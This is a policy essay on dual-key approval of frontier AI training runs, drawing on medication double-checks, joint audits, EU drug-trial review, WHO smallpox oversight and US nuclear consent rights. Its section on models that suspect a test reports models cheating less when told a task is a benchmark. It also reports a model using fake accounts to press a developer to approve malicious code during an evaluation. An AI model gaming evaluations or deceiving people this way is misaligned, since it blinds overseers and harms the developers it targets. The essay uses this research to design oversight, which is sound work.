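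For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these. The nurses double-checked more than 90% of those doses, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. Where the rules required a double-check, doing one made no significant difference to the error rate. The odds of an error were 0.89 times those without a proper check (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

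When nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps they paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help. But the nurses were not assigned at random, so the voluntary checks may also have differed in other ways. The study included so few independent checks that it provides almost no evidence about them.

Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies, but only three were of good quality, and one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, counted 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors that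 one nurse would have made, far less than an independent checker who caught 80% of errors should have prevented.

Experiments have been more favourable to second checks. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case, and the double checks found more errors. In six French emergency departments, doctors presented cases to a colleague three times a day and heard the colleague's response. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, this significantly reduced adverse events, mainly near misses. The French doctors did not check each other blind, but having to explain a case aloud to someone who would respond still seems to have helped.

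*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how nurses follow double-checking rules. Nurses skipped checks when they were busy, when no second nurse was free and when the risk seemed low. The review also notes that a second check can shift responsibility between the two nurses, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. An official at a new international body might similarly hesitate to contradict the much larger regulator of a powerful state.

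A nurse's check, like a missile crew's check of a code, usually has a right answer, so the percentages don't carry over to the review of a training run. But the way people respond to a rule requiring a second signature does seem likely to carry over. They sign, and save time by skimping on the independent work that was supposed to come first.

#### Joint audits

Company accounts are closer to a training dossier in size and difficulty. France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two separate audit firms, which sign a joint opinion. Denmark had a similar rule for listed companies until 2005, and after its repeal researchers could compare joint and single audits in the same country. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen reported in 2017 that Danish joint audits cost more but were no better by the measure they used, abnormal accruals, which are the part of reported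 profit that cash flow and ordinary business do not explain. A high figure may indicate manipulation.

Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye explained in a 2014 theoretical paper how a second auditor could do harm. If a large audit firm shares the work with a small and less capable one, each has an incentive to rely on the other's effort, and the evidence may become less precise. The company may also play the two auditors off against each other to get the opinion it wants.

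Abnormal accruals are a crude measure, so the Danish result can't rule out a benefit. Joint auditors also divide the work, while two regulators might each examine the whole file. The audit research still suggests being especially careful about pairing a strong reviewer with a weak one, as many treaties would do.

### Models that suspect a test

Both reviewers use tests of a model's behaviour at checkpoints. They also use them before training, to look for signs in the firm's earlier models of what the next one may do. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the results will mislead both reviewers in the same way.

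*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on AISI's testing of frontier models before release. The researchers found that many of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

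A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Tools that read the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

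In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. With an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, two regulators using obvious tests could both record a rate near 7% and both underestimate how often the model cheats.

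Two reviewers who shared a misleading test could also both refuse an acceptable run. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered the score.

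Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*), so foreign testers can't avoid this problem by choosing models from elsewhere.

Suppose that in 10 of every 100 dangerous runs the model behaves well in any test it recognises, so both reviewers miss all ten. Each reviewer also misses ten of the other 90, independently. Each then has a miss rate of 20%, but together they miss about 11% of dangerous runs, rather than the 4% expected if all their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is roughly 0.44. Adding more reviewers with similar tests would never bring the joint miss rate below 10%.

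Reviewers can still disagree usefully about the same behaviour. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed it was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One credited improved training, and the other thought the models were aware of the test. A home regulator that heard only one explanation might draw the wrong conclusion about the State A firm's next model.

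*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators against excusing bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a simulation. In the paper's reconstructions of the incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

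### Keeping the second opinion independent

Treaty drafters can try to reduce the correlation between the reviewers' errors, make each reviewer more careful, or do both. Suppose each reviewer misses 35% of mistakes and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, so 23.6% of mistakes get past both. Bringing each reviewer's miss rate back to 20% would cut that share to 12%. Removing all the correlation would cut it almost as much, but complete independence isn't achievable, so drafters should probably address carelessness first.

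The most obvious remedy for shared tests is for each reviewer to write its own set and keep it secret from the other reviewer and the firm. A faulty question would then mislead one reviewer instead of two, and a leak would spoil only one set. This would duplicate the work of scarce specialists and use more computing time, and the firm would have to give the international body enough access to run its tests privately. Separate sets would also do little about a model that can recognise tests in general.

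Using different methods can reveal mistakes in that blind spot. State A's regulator could test the model's behaviour directly, while the international body examined the model's internal state or compared tests with records of how the firm's earlier models behaved in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. These methods are expensive and may require confidential user data. They also make disagreements harder to resolve, because the two reviewers will have different measurements. Dividing the questions between the reviewers would reduce the overlap further, but would leave each question with only one examiner.

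Blind first opinions address the habit that Westbrook and colleagues observed. Each reviewer would submit a dated, written opinion before seeing the other's, and the two would then meet to discuss their differences, as the French doctors did with their cases. The treaty would have to prohibit informal exchanges beforehand, since a phone call is enough for one reviewer's view to influence the other's. Working separately slows the start of the review, when each reviewer may spend days on a problem that the other has already solved. It also deprives a small international staff of the home regulator's help when they need it most.

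Naming a person responsible for each finding makes it harder to leave the work to someone else. An official would sign a specific statement, such as that the firm's outgoing network traffic can't carry a copy of the model, and would say whether they had tested this or adopted the other regulator's result. Specific instructions also help in hospitals. In a simulation listed by ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, nurses detected 80% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist told them to verify the patient's identity, compared with 15% when it didn't. But if both reviewers use the same checklist, both may miss whatever it omits. Officials who know that an inquiry could name them also have a reason to refuse when in doubt, which makes written refusals even more necessary.

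Regulators could test whether a second approval catches more mistakes by having an outside team plant flaws in practice dossiers and record which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing any given flaw, then out of 40 planted flaws they should both miss one or two if their errors are independent, and about five if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Chance could obscure a difference this small, so regulators would need to repeat the exercise, and every practice dossier would take staff away from real applications.

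## Dividing the questions between the two reviewers

A treaty can assign the home regulator and the international body the same questions about a training run, separate lists, or a common core to which each can add its own questions. Separate tests and blind first opinions help only with questions that both reviewers answer, so drafters have to settle the division early.

The illustrative reviewers from before each miss 20% of dangerous runs and refuse 10% of acceptable ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that every dangerous run has one dangerous flaw, and that half of these flaws and half of the wrongful refusals concern questions in the common core.

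| Division | Dangerous runs permitted | Acceptable runs refused | Speed | Room for political refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer every question | 12% | 14.5% | Slowest, with two full reviews | Wide, because the international body can object to anything in the dossier |
| Each answers different questions | 20% | About 10% | Fastest, with no duplicated work | Narrow, because the international body has a short list |
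| Both answer a core and each adds its own | 16% | About 12% | In between | Narrow if the treaty defines the core precisely |

The strict split permits the largest number of dangerous runs because only one reviewer looks for any given flaw. It would do as well as full duplication if specialising cut each reviewer's miss rate to 12%. State A's officials might reach that rate on export controls, which they handle every day. Nobody has comparable practice with loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

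The common core should therefore contain the questions where a mistake could be catastrophic. If it covered 80% of dangerous flaws, the two reviewers would permit 13.6% of dangerous runs, not much more than under full duplication.

### How the European Union reviews drug trials

The European Union has used a common core for drug trials since 2022. A company or university that wants to test a drug in several member states (the "sponsor") submits one dossier through an EU portal and proposes one of those states to lead the review. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* divides the assessment into two parts.

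Part I covers the expected benefits, the risks to participants, the reliability of the data and the manufacture of the drug. The answers to these scientific questions should be the same in every state, so the states produce one joint assessment. In Part II, each state assesses local matters, such as how doctors will obtain patients' consent, whether the hospitals are suitable and who will compensate anyone the trial injures.

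The review follows a fixed timetable:

1. The lead state has 10 days to check that the dossier is complete.
2. It drafts Part I within the next 26 days.
3. All the states concerned review the draft for 12 days and submit their concerns.
4. The lead state has seven days to finish Part I, and must record how it dealt with each concern.
5. Each state completes its own Part II in the same 45 days, then has five days to issue a single decision on the trial.

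Only the lead state may ask the sponsor questions about Part I, and doing so can extend the review by up to 31 days. If a state misses the final deadline, the conclusion on Part I counts as its decision.

A favourable Part I binds every state concerned, with few exceptions. Article 8, in the chapter *Authorisation procedure for a clinical trial*, lets a state disagree on only three grounds:

- Participants would receive worse treatment than patients normally get in that state.
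- The trial would break certain national laws, such as restrictions on the use of particular human or animal cells.
- The state raised a concern about participants' safety or the reliability of the data during the joint review.

The dissenting state must send a detailed justification to the Commission, all member states and the sponsor, and offer an appeal. An unfavourable Part I assessment, however, binds every state, and the sponsor can only apply again.

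A government that can't use any of the three listed grounds may still get a refusal through an ethics committee. A state must refuse a trial if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country, and national law may let that committee examine Part I questions as well. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it listed precise grounds in one article and let the international body refuse "in the public interest" in another.

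#### How well the procedure works

The joint review may have brought approval dates in different countries closer together. *Experiences and challenges with the new European Clinical Trials Regulation* compares several trials. Under an earlier voluntary procedure, approval of one trial took from 83 days in France to 253 days in Austria. Under the new rules, approval of a related trial took from 77 days in Belgium to 98 days in Ireland, but approval of another took from 16 days in Italy to 86 days in Ireland. These are too few trials to prove much. The Council of the EU puts the average for multinational trials at about 116 days.

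Dividing the questions causes some of the delay. EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry's federation, complained that states often finish Part II before Part I. A late question about the science can then force the sponsor to change local documents that a state has already assessed. The State A firm could face the same problem if the home regulator approved its data centre and the international body then demanded stronger containment. The home regulator should wait to decide on the site until the core is settled.

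In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relying more on the lead state. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act (Regulation)* (2026) shows that the proposal would delete the third ground, on safety and data. A state could use the other two only if it had raised the matter in a seven-day review and thought the lead state had not dealt with it properly. The European Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026) also lists "increased trust and reliance" among the aims.

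The German Medical Association supports giving the lead state a stronger role and cutting the maximum review time from 106 days to 75. But it warns that ethics committees without enough time may treat their assessment as a formality. It also wants each state to keep control over consent, doctors' qualifications and the suitability of hospitals. In June 2026 the member states were still negotiating, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive*.

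#### What an AI treaty could borrow

EU states share a legislature and a court, and a state that refuses a clinical trial at least keeps it out of its own hospitals. No country could protect itself in the same way from a dangerous model trained abroad. An AI treaty should therefore keep safety as a ground for refusal, which the Commission wants to delete, because protection from such models is the main reason for having an international key.

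State A should not act as lead state either, because the second review would then start from State A's own conclusion.

Other parts of the EU procedure would transfer well. The international body could refuse only on listed grounds, and only over a concern it had raised with the firm during the review. It would also have to record how it dealt with State A's answers.

The EU also lets a sponsor ask for a decision on Part I alone and apply for Part II within two years, if the sponsor declares that no substantial new scientific information has appeared. The State A firm could similarly get a decision on the core while still building its data centre. Two years is far too long for AI, and a few months would be safer.

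### How WHO reviews research on live smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) authorises only two laboratories to keep variola virus, which causes smallpox: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. WHO set up an expert committee in 1999 to oversee all research with the live virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's remit also covers inspections of both laboratories and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers.

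A scientific subcommittee assesses the laboratories' proposals. A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, requires that the research benefit public health and that WHO's members have access to any resulting drugs, vaccines or tests, according to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024). In 2013–2014 the subcommittee approved extensions of existing projects but not the one new proposal, WHO reported after the committee's October 2014 meeting.

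The committee advises WHO, which makes the decision. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reports that after the committee recommended letting the two research teams insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus, WHO still had to approve the experiment. More sensitive work went through extra stages. WHO (2004) records that the committee sent questions about genetically engineering the virus to a biosafety group, and then to another WHO committee for a final decision.

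It is less clear how far WHO's decision binds the American and Russian authorities. The system rests on World Health Assembly resolutions, which are normally recommendations rather than binding law. WHO cannot fine a laboratory or seize its virus. Each government controls its laboratory's budget, staff and safety permits, so it could block an experiment that WHO had approved. WHO's approval is therefore probably a strong recommendation in law, although both countries have treated it as part of the procedure. They submit research plans and accept inspections every two years, and WHO inspected the Atlanta laboratory in April–May 2026.

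The smallpox system is also much smaller than an AI regime would be. It covers two state laboratories and a virus that nobody sells, so refusing an experiment gives no rival company an advantage. The State A firm, by contrast, expects to earn billions from its model.

WHO asks whether an experiment is useful enough to justify handling the virus. That test is less worth copying in an AI treaty, because if the international body had to answer the same question, State A's competitors could always argue that the world did not need another State A model. State A's regulator is better placed to weigh the benefits.

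The extra stages for genetic engineering are a better model. A treaty could name kinds of training that always get closer examination, such as training on detailed pathogen data.

### A division for the State A run

The table gives the home regulator the questions about State A's own law and institutions. The international body alone decides whether the run respects the treaty's compute limits. Both decide the questions about theft, loss of control and mass-casualty misuse.

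| Question | Home regulator | International body | Evidence before training | What a checkpoint adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the site and its staff secure? | Decides | Receives the result | Inspections and staff vetting | Little |
| Is the firm fit to do this? | Decides | No vote | Ownership, finances and past violations | Whether it has kept its promises so far |
| Does the plan comply with export controls? | Decides | No vote | Licences and purchase records | Little |
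| Does it comply with domestic law, and could the firm pay for damage? | Decides | No vote | Legal review and insurance | Little |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Decides | Decides | Practice attacks on the data centre | Whether the defences work during a real run |
| Could the model escape control? | Decides | Decides | Safety case and tests of earlier models | How the new model behaves |
| Could it help someone kill large numbers of people? | Decides | Decides | Tests of earlier models and capability forecasts | What the new model can do |
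| Is the run within the agreed compute limits? | Supplies the figures | Decides | Number of chips and planned duration | FLOP used so far |

Only the international body needs a closed list of grounds for refusal, because its refusal overrides another government's decision. It has no vote on the character of a firm's directors, but it doesn't have to accept false documents. If the firm has lied about its chips, the body can refuse because the evidence on compute is unreliable.

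A narrower version would leave loss of control and mass-casualty misuse entirely to the international body. That would save State A some work, but only one reviewer would examine the most dangerous risks.

### What reviewers can know before training

Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators see clinical trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company does. An application to start a training run comes earlier in the process and is closer to a request to begin testing a new drug on people.

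The main document would be a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators prepare similar cases before they build or run a power plant. Belfield suggests that the case cover the capabilities and risks the developer expects, its information security and its plans for testing.

The State A firm might argue, for instance, that nobody could copy the model out of the data centre unnoticed. If the weights fill two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries at most 10 gigabytes a day, sending them would take 200 days, twice the length of the run. Reviewers can check each step of this argument by measuring the outgoing connection and looking for others. They would also need to ask about routes the firm left out, such as an employee with a hard drive.

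Tests of the firm's earlier models are the only direct evidence of how its models behave. They can show whether its containment worked last time and which kinds of misconduct its training tends to produce. They are less useful for predicting how a much larger model will behave, and even successive versions can differ, as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did in peralice's experiment.

The firm can also forecast what the new model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* warns of "emergent" capabilities, sudden jumps in a particular ability that developers did not predict. The firm should therefore give a range for each dangerous ability, so that reviewers can later tell whether the forecast was wrong.

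Stopping rules commit the firm to its forecast. Suppose the firm's last model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and the firm expects the new one to complete 35–45% at 10^26 FLOP. The permit could require a pause if the new model completes more than 50%. That would show that the firm's forecasting method had failed, which matters even if the model is not yet dangerous. The rule should also specify who runs the test and who may allow training to resume.

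Only a checkpoint can show what the new model can do and whether the forecast was right. *Certified Safe* proposes that, during training, the regulator list the requirements for release and the firm plan an experiment to meet each one. Under a dual key, each reviewer could write the requirements for its own questions, and both would have to agree on the requirements for the core questions.

### Three hard cases

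#### Weight security

Governments and the international body both want to prevent theft, but State A will not want foreign officials to study its defences. Belfield expects that companies may need help from their own countries' intelligence services to protect a model against other states. Those services will be reluctant to explain their methods to a council on which their adversaries sit.

One answer is for the treaty to set a standard of protection and let State A choose how to meet it. A team that both sides accept would then attack the data centre and tell the international body only whether it succeeded and how much time and help it had. The body would learn less than it would from a full inspection, and a failed attack would not prove that a better team would also fail.

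The international body still needs its own vote, because State A's government might want to copy the weights itself. A home regulator can't credibly certify that a model is safe from the government it belongs to.

#### A run split across two states

Suppose the firm puts 300,000 of its chips in State A and 200,000 in State B. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval works best when regulators can identify the thing they are regulating, which in drug regulation is the molecule. For AI, that thing should be the whole training run, wherever the chips are. If each site counted separately, the firm could stay under a threshold of 10^27 FLOP by splitting its 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP run equally between the two states instead.

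The EU's division works well here. The international body would make one decision on the model, State A would be the home regulator for the core, and each state would decide on its own site. The treaty should assign the home regulator by a fixed rule, such as where the firm has its headquarters. If AI firms could propose their home regulator, as EU sponsors can propose their lead state, they would look for the most lenient one.

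If State B refused, the firm could still train in State A alone, though the run would take about 167 days instead of 100. That change of plan should go back to both reviewers. If State B agreed, both sites would probably hold copies of the weights, and a thief would target the site with weaker protection. State A therefore has good reason to make its approval depend on security in State B.

#### Further training of an approved model

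After the run, the firm might use another 10^26 FLOP to train the model to work as an autonomous agent. This would add only about 6% to the total compute but could greatly change what the model can do.

Under EU clinical trial law, a sponsor needs fresh approval for a "substantial modification", a change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data. An AI treaty could use a similar test for changes to a model, but the firm would usually be the first to judge whether a change qualified, and would have a reason to decide that it didn't.

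A rule that combined two tests would be harder to evade than either test alone. The firm would need new approval from both reviewers if further training exceeded a set amount of compute, or if it added an ability on a published list, such as designing biological experiments. The firm would have to count all the compute used since the last approval, so that it couldn't avoid review by dividing one large change into ten small ones. The home regulator alone would review a move to another building in State A, unless the move weakened the protection of the weights.

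### Whether national security can stay separate

Critics can object that the division is artificial because the same abilities matter to both reviewers. A model that finds flaws in power-grid software could help State A defend its own grid or attack a neighbour's, and it could do serious damage if it escaped control. When the international body tests for that last risk, it also learns something about State A's military strength.

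The best reply is that the treaty gives the two reviewers different decisions to make, even when they use the same evidence, such as a test of the model's hacking ability. State A decides whether it wants such a model, and doesn't need to persuade anyone abroad that the model is in the national interest. The international body decides whether someone could steal the model or whether it could act on its own, and may not refuse approval merely because the model would make State A stronger. Similarly, WHO's inspectors examine how safely the American and Russian laboratories handle the smallpox virus, which is of obvious military interest, but they don't decide whether either country should know so much about it.

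This reply fails if the main danger is State A itself, because a neighbour that fears an attack by State A will not be reassured by how well it guards the weights. The international body could hardly judge State A's intentions without becoming a forum for the two countries' quarrel. Agreed compute limits are more suitable because they restrict how powerful a model any member may build, and inspectors can check them by counting chips and hours. Governments would have to negotiate those limits before anyone applied for a run. If they can't agree on a number and leave the question to the reviewers, the same dispute will return in the first contested application.

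## US consent rights over reprocessing as a working second key

The international body needs a way to enforce its answers as well as a list of questions to decide. In the nuclear trade, the United States has enforced its refusals by controlling supply. A country that buys American reactors or fuel must normally get American permission, in addition to its own government's, before it extracts plutonium from the used fuel.

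Some of the uranium in a power reactor turns into plutonium. Used fuel is a little under 1% plutonium, mixed with waste so radioactive that nobody can safely handle it. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure, a plant that reprocesses 200 tonnes of used fuel a year separates enough for about 200 bombs. Uranium enrichment is a similar worry, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs.

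### What the Atomic Energy Act requires

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. In 1978 Congress tightened the export rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 123 of the Act sets out what a nuclear cooperation agreement with another country must contain. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, lists nine conditions for agreements with states without nuclear weapons.

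The seventh condition, the consent clause in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the customer to guarantee that it will not reprocess or enrich American material without prior US approval. The clause also covers material used in or produced with American-supplied reactors, so a Japanese utility that burns Canadian uranium in an American-supplied reactor needs US consent to extract the plutonium.

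Other conditions support the consent clause. Safeguards (inspections and accounting) continue for as long as the customer has the material, even after the agreement ends. The United States can demand its material and equipment back if the customer explodes a nuclear device or abandons IAEA safeguards. The president may exempt a customer from any of the nine conditions, but then the agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it.

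Section 131, which govinfo also publishes, governs "subsequent arrangements", the later approvals that a customer needs under an existing agreement. A request to reprocess goes through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Energy obtains the Secretary of State's agreement and consults the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
2. If any of the four thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to the spread of nuclear weapons, the Secretary of State has 60 days to write a public assessment.
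3. The Secretary of Energy publishes a notice, with a finding that the arrangement will not harm American defence and security, and waits at least 15 days.
4. The Secretary of Energy also sends the foreign affairs committees of both houses a report giving reasons. Another waiting period, of 15 days of continuous session, can run at the same time.

If a plant had neither reprocessed power-reactor fuel nor received American approval to do so before 10 March 1978, the Secretaries of Energy and State must also judge that reprocessing will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the customer could turn the material into a bomb. For other plants, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

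The timely warning test is hard to pass if read strictly. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide into bomb components in one to three weeks, but its inspectors aim to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. The Act makes timely warning the foremost consideration but not the only one, so officials can still approve a plant in a country they trust. That discretion also made it easy to treat customers differently.

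An AI treaty could likewise compare the time a violation takes with the time inspectors need to notice it. If inspectors checked the State A firm's chips every 30 days, they would discover an unapproved 100-day run with at least 70 days left. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, too quickly for periodic inspections to stop it, so the reviewers would have to rely on prevention.

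Section 131 provides for "timely consideration" of reprocessing requests. It requires the agencies to set deadlines for one another's opinions and to name the officials responsible for meeting them. But it sets no deadline for the final answer, and the customer may not reprocess without an answer.

### How the United States used its consent

| Partner | What was at issue | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
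| Japan, 1977 | Opening the Tokai Mura plant | About five months | Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes in two years, with conditions |
| Japan, 1988 | An end to case-by-case requests | About five years of talks | The United States gave consent 30 years in advance |
| Euratom, 1995 | An American demand for a consent right it lacked | 17 years | Euratom accepted the right and received advance consent |
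| India, 2010 | Reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors | About 18 months | The United States approved two future plants |
| South Korea, 2015 | Advance consent to reprocess and enrich | About four and a half years | South Korea could do some early laboratory work |
| South Korea, since 2025 | Wider rights to do both | More than a year so far | The United States has promised support but granted no new rights |

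#### Japan

Japan had almost finished its reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura when President Carter announced in April 1977 that the United States would indefinitely put off commercial reprocessing at home. He also wanted to discourage it abroad. Under a 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess American fuel only if both governments determined that inspectors could safeguard it effectively. The clause was about inspection, but it gave American officials an opening to argue about whether Japan should separate plutonium at all.

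In September the two governments agreed that Japan could reprocess 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. Japan also put off building a plant to convert the plutonium into oxide for fuel, and agreed to study a process that would leave it mixed with uranium. Both sides compromised, Japan because it depended on the United States for nearly all its enriched uranium, and the United States because an important ally had already paid for the reprocessing plant.

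The settlement was temporary, so the two governments had to keep revisiting it. Japan also needed US permission to send used fuel to Europe. Kerr and Nikitin report that the first test of section 131 came in August 1978, over a shipment to Britain for reprocessing, and that similar approvals followed until 1988.

The 1988 agreement replaced these requests with programmatic consent, which is permission given in advance for a described class of activities. This consent covered reprocessing at listed Japanese plants and shipments of used fuel to Europe. A separate arrangement that October gave 30 years' consent for returning the plutonium to Japan by sea. Either government could suspend its consent only in exceptional cases, such as a serious breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress let the agreement through despite controversy among its members.

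Programmatic consent gave Japan's utilities the certainty they wanted, but it put no limit on how much plutonium Japan could accumulate. Japan's reactors used much less than the reprocessing plants separated, and the stock grew to more than 40 tonnes, most of it held in Britain and France. That is enough for about 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. In 2018 Japan promised to reduce the stock.

An AI treaty could allow programmatic consent for, for example, repeated runs of the same kind of model in one data centre under the same security. The consent should cap total compute as well as the size of each run, and should expire within months.

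#### Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, had bought American fuel since the late 1950s under agreements that gave the United States no veto over reprocessing inside the Community. The 1978 law required the president to renegotiate them. Euratom at first refused to discuss changes, with France the most opposed, and the United States stopped nuclear fuel exports for about three months until the Europeans agreed to talk.

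The stoppage led to talks but did not win the United States its consent right. From 1980, presidents signed a waiver every year so that exports could continue. Europe was opening its own enrichment plants and already had large reprocessing plants in Britain and France, so it could wait. The two sides signed a new agreement in November 1995, when the old one was about to expire. Euratom accepted the principle of American consent, and the United States gave that consent in advance for European plants.

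Euratom also had a fair complaint that Congress had changed the terms after Europe had built reactors in reliance on them. An international body that tightened its standards would face the same complaint from a firm that had already installed half a million chips. It could apply new standards only to new applications, unless it found a danger serious enough to justify stopping an approved run.

#### India

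After the 1978 law, the United States stopped shipping fuel to the American-built reactors at Tarapur in India. France took over in 1982, and China and Russia supplied fuel later. India still left the used American fuel in storage for many years, so the old promise apparently kept some force after US deliveries ended.

In the 2008 cooperation agreement, the United States consented to India reprocessing American-supplied material, provided that India first built a new plant under IAEA safeguards and the two countries agreed on procedures. India asked in February 2009 to begin talks on the procedures, and the two countries signed an arrangement on 30 July 2010. It covers two new plants and lets American officials visit to check physical protection. A third plant would need a new arrangement, which would have to go to Congress.

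The suspension terms are unusually detailed. The United States may suspend its consent if reprocessing would seriously threaten its national security or the protection of the plant or its material, but it must consult India first. A suspension may last more than three months only if the United States gives written reasons for extending it. After six months, the two governments must discuss compensation for the damage to India's economy. American companies have not yet built a power reactor in India under the agreement, so nobody knows how these terms would work in a dispute.

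An AI treaty could borrow the consultation and the written reasons, but it would need much shorter time limits. At $2 per chip-hour, the State A firm's 500,000 chips cost $24 million a day whether or not they are training. Ninety idle days would cost about $2.2 billion, almost as much as the whole run.

#### South Korea

South Korea wanted terms like Japan's, especially for pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt to separate used fuel and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. South Korean engineers argued that the mixture would be hard to use in a bomb, but American officials still counted the method as reprocessing. The talks lasted from 2010 to 2015, and the old agreement would have expired in 2014 without a two-year extension.

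The 2015 agreement let South Korea carry out the early stages of pyroprocessing research on used fuel in named laboratories and send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. It gave South Korea no right to reprocess at home, but it created a joint commission to consider further requests for wider permission, including for enrichment to less than 20% uranium-235.

Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Trump reopened the question at a summit in October 2025. In their joint fact sheet, published in November, the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Formal talks began on 2 June 2026. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) lists the options under discussion as a complete revision of the 2015 agreement, a partial amendment and new implementing rules.

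Trade complicated the talks. South Korea had also promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나* (김, 2026) reported that by September American negotiators wanted to link a reprocessing project to that investment. The amount a government invests abroad does not affect the safety of its reprocessing plant. In November, *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reported that delays in the investment were holding up nuclear cooperation.

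The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may slow progress further. Experts at a Seoul roundtable expected closer congressional oversight (Park, 2026, *S. Korea must engage separately with Democratic Congress, Republican administration*). An opposition lawmaker in Seoul complained on 13 November that there had been little progress in the year since the fact sheet (배, 2026, *김건 의원 "한미 조인트 팩트시트 1년에도 핵잠수함·원자력 협력 제자리*).

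South Korea also wants American fuel for nuclear-powered submarines. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) explains that section 123 agreements rule out military use, so the government is seeking a separate military arrangement under section 91 of the Act.

### Why customers accepted the condition, and when they stopped

American consent rights worked because customers agreed to them as part of a purchase and expected to need more fuel. A reactor operator has to refuel every year or two, so the United States could respond to a breach by withholding the next delivery. Japan had few alternatives to American fuel in 1977, but Europe soon had several and resisted giving the United States consent rights for 17 years.

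Customers could also choose another supplier from the start. Russia now offers reactors together with fuel and financing, and some governments prefer a supplier that sets fewer conditions. American negotiators therefore have to weigh stricter conditions against the risk that the customer will buy from another country and accept no American conditions. An international regulator would face the same problem if firms could move their training runs to countries outside the treaty.

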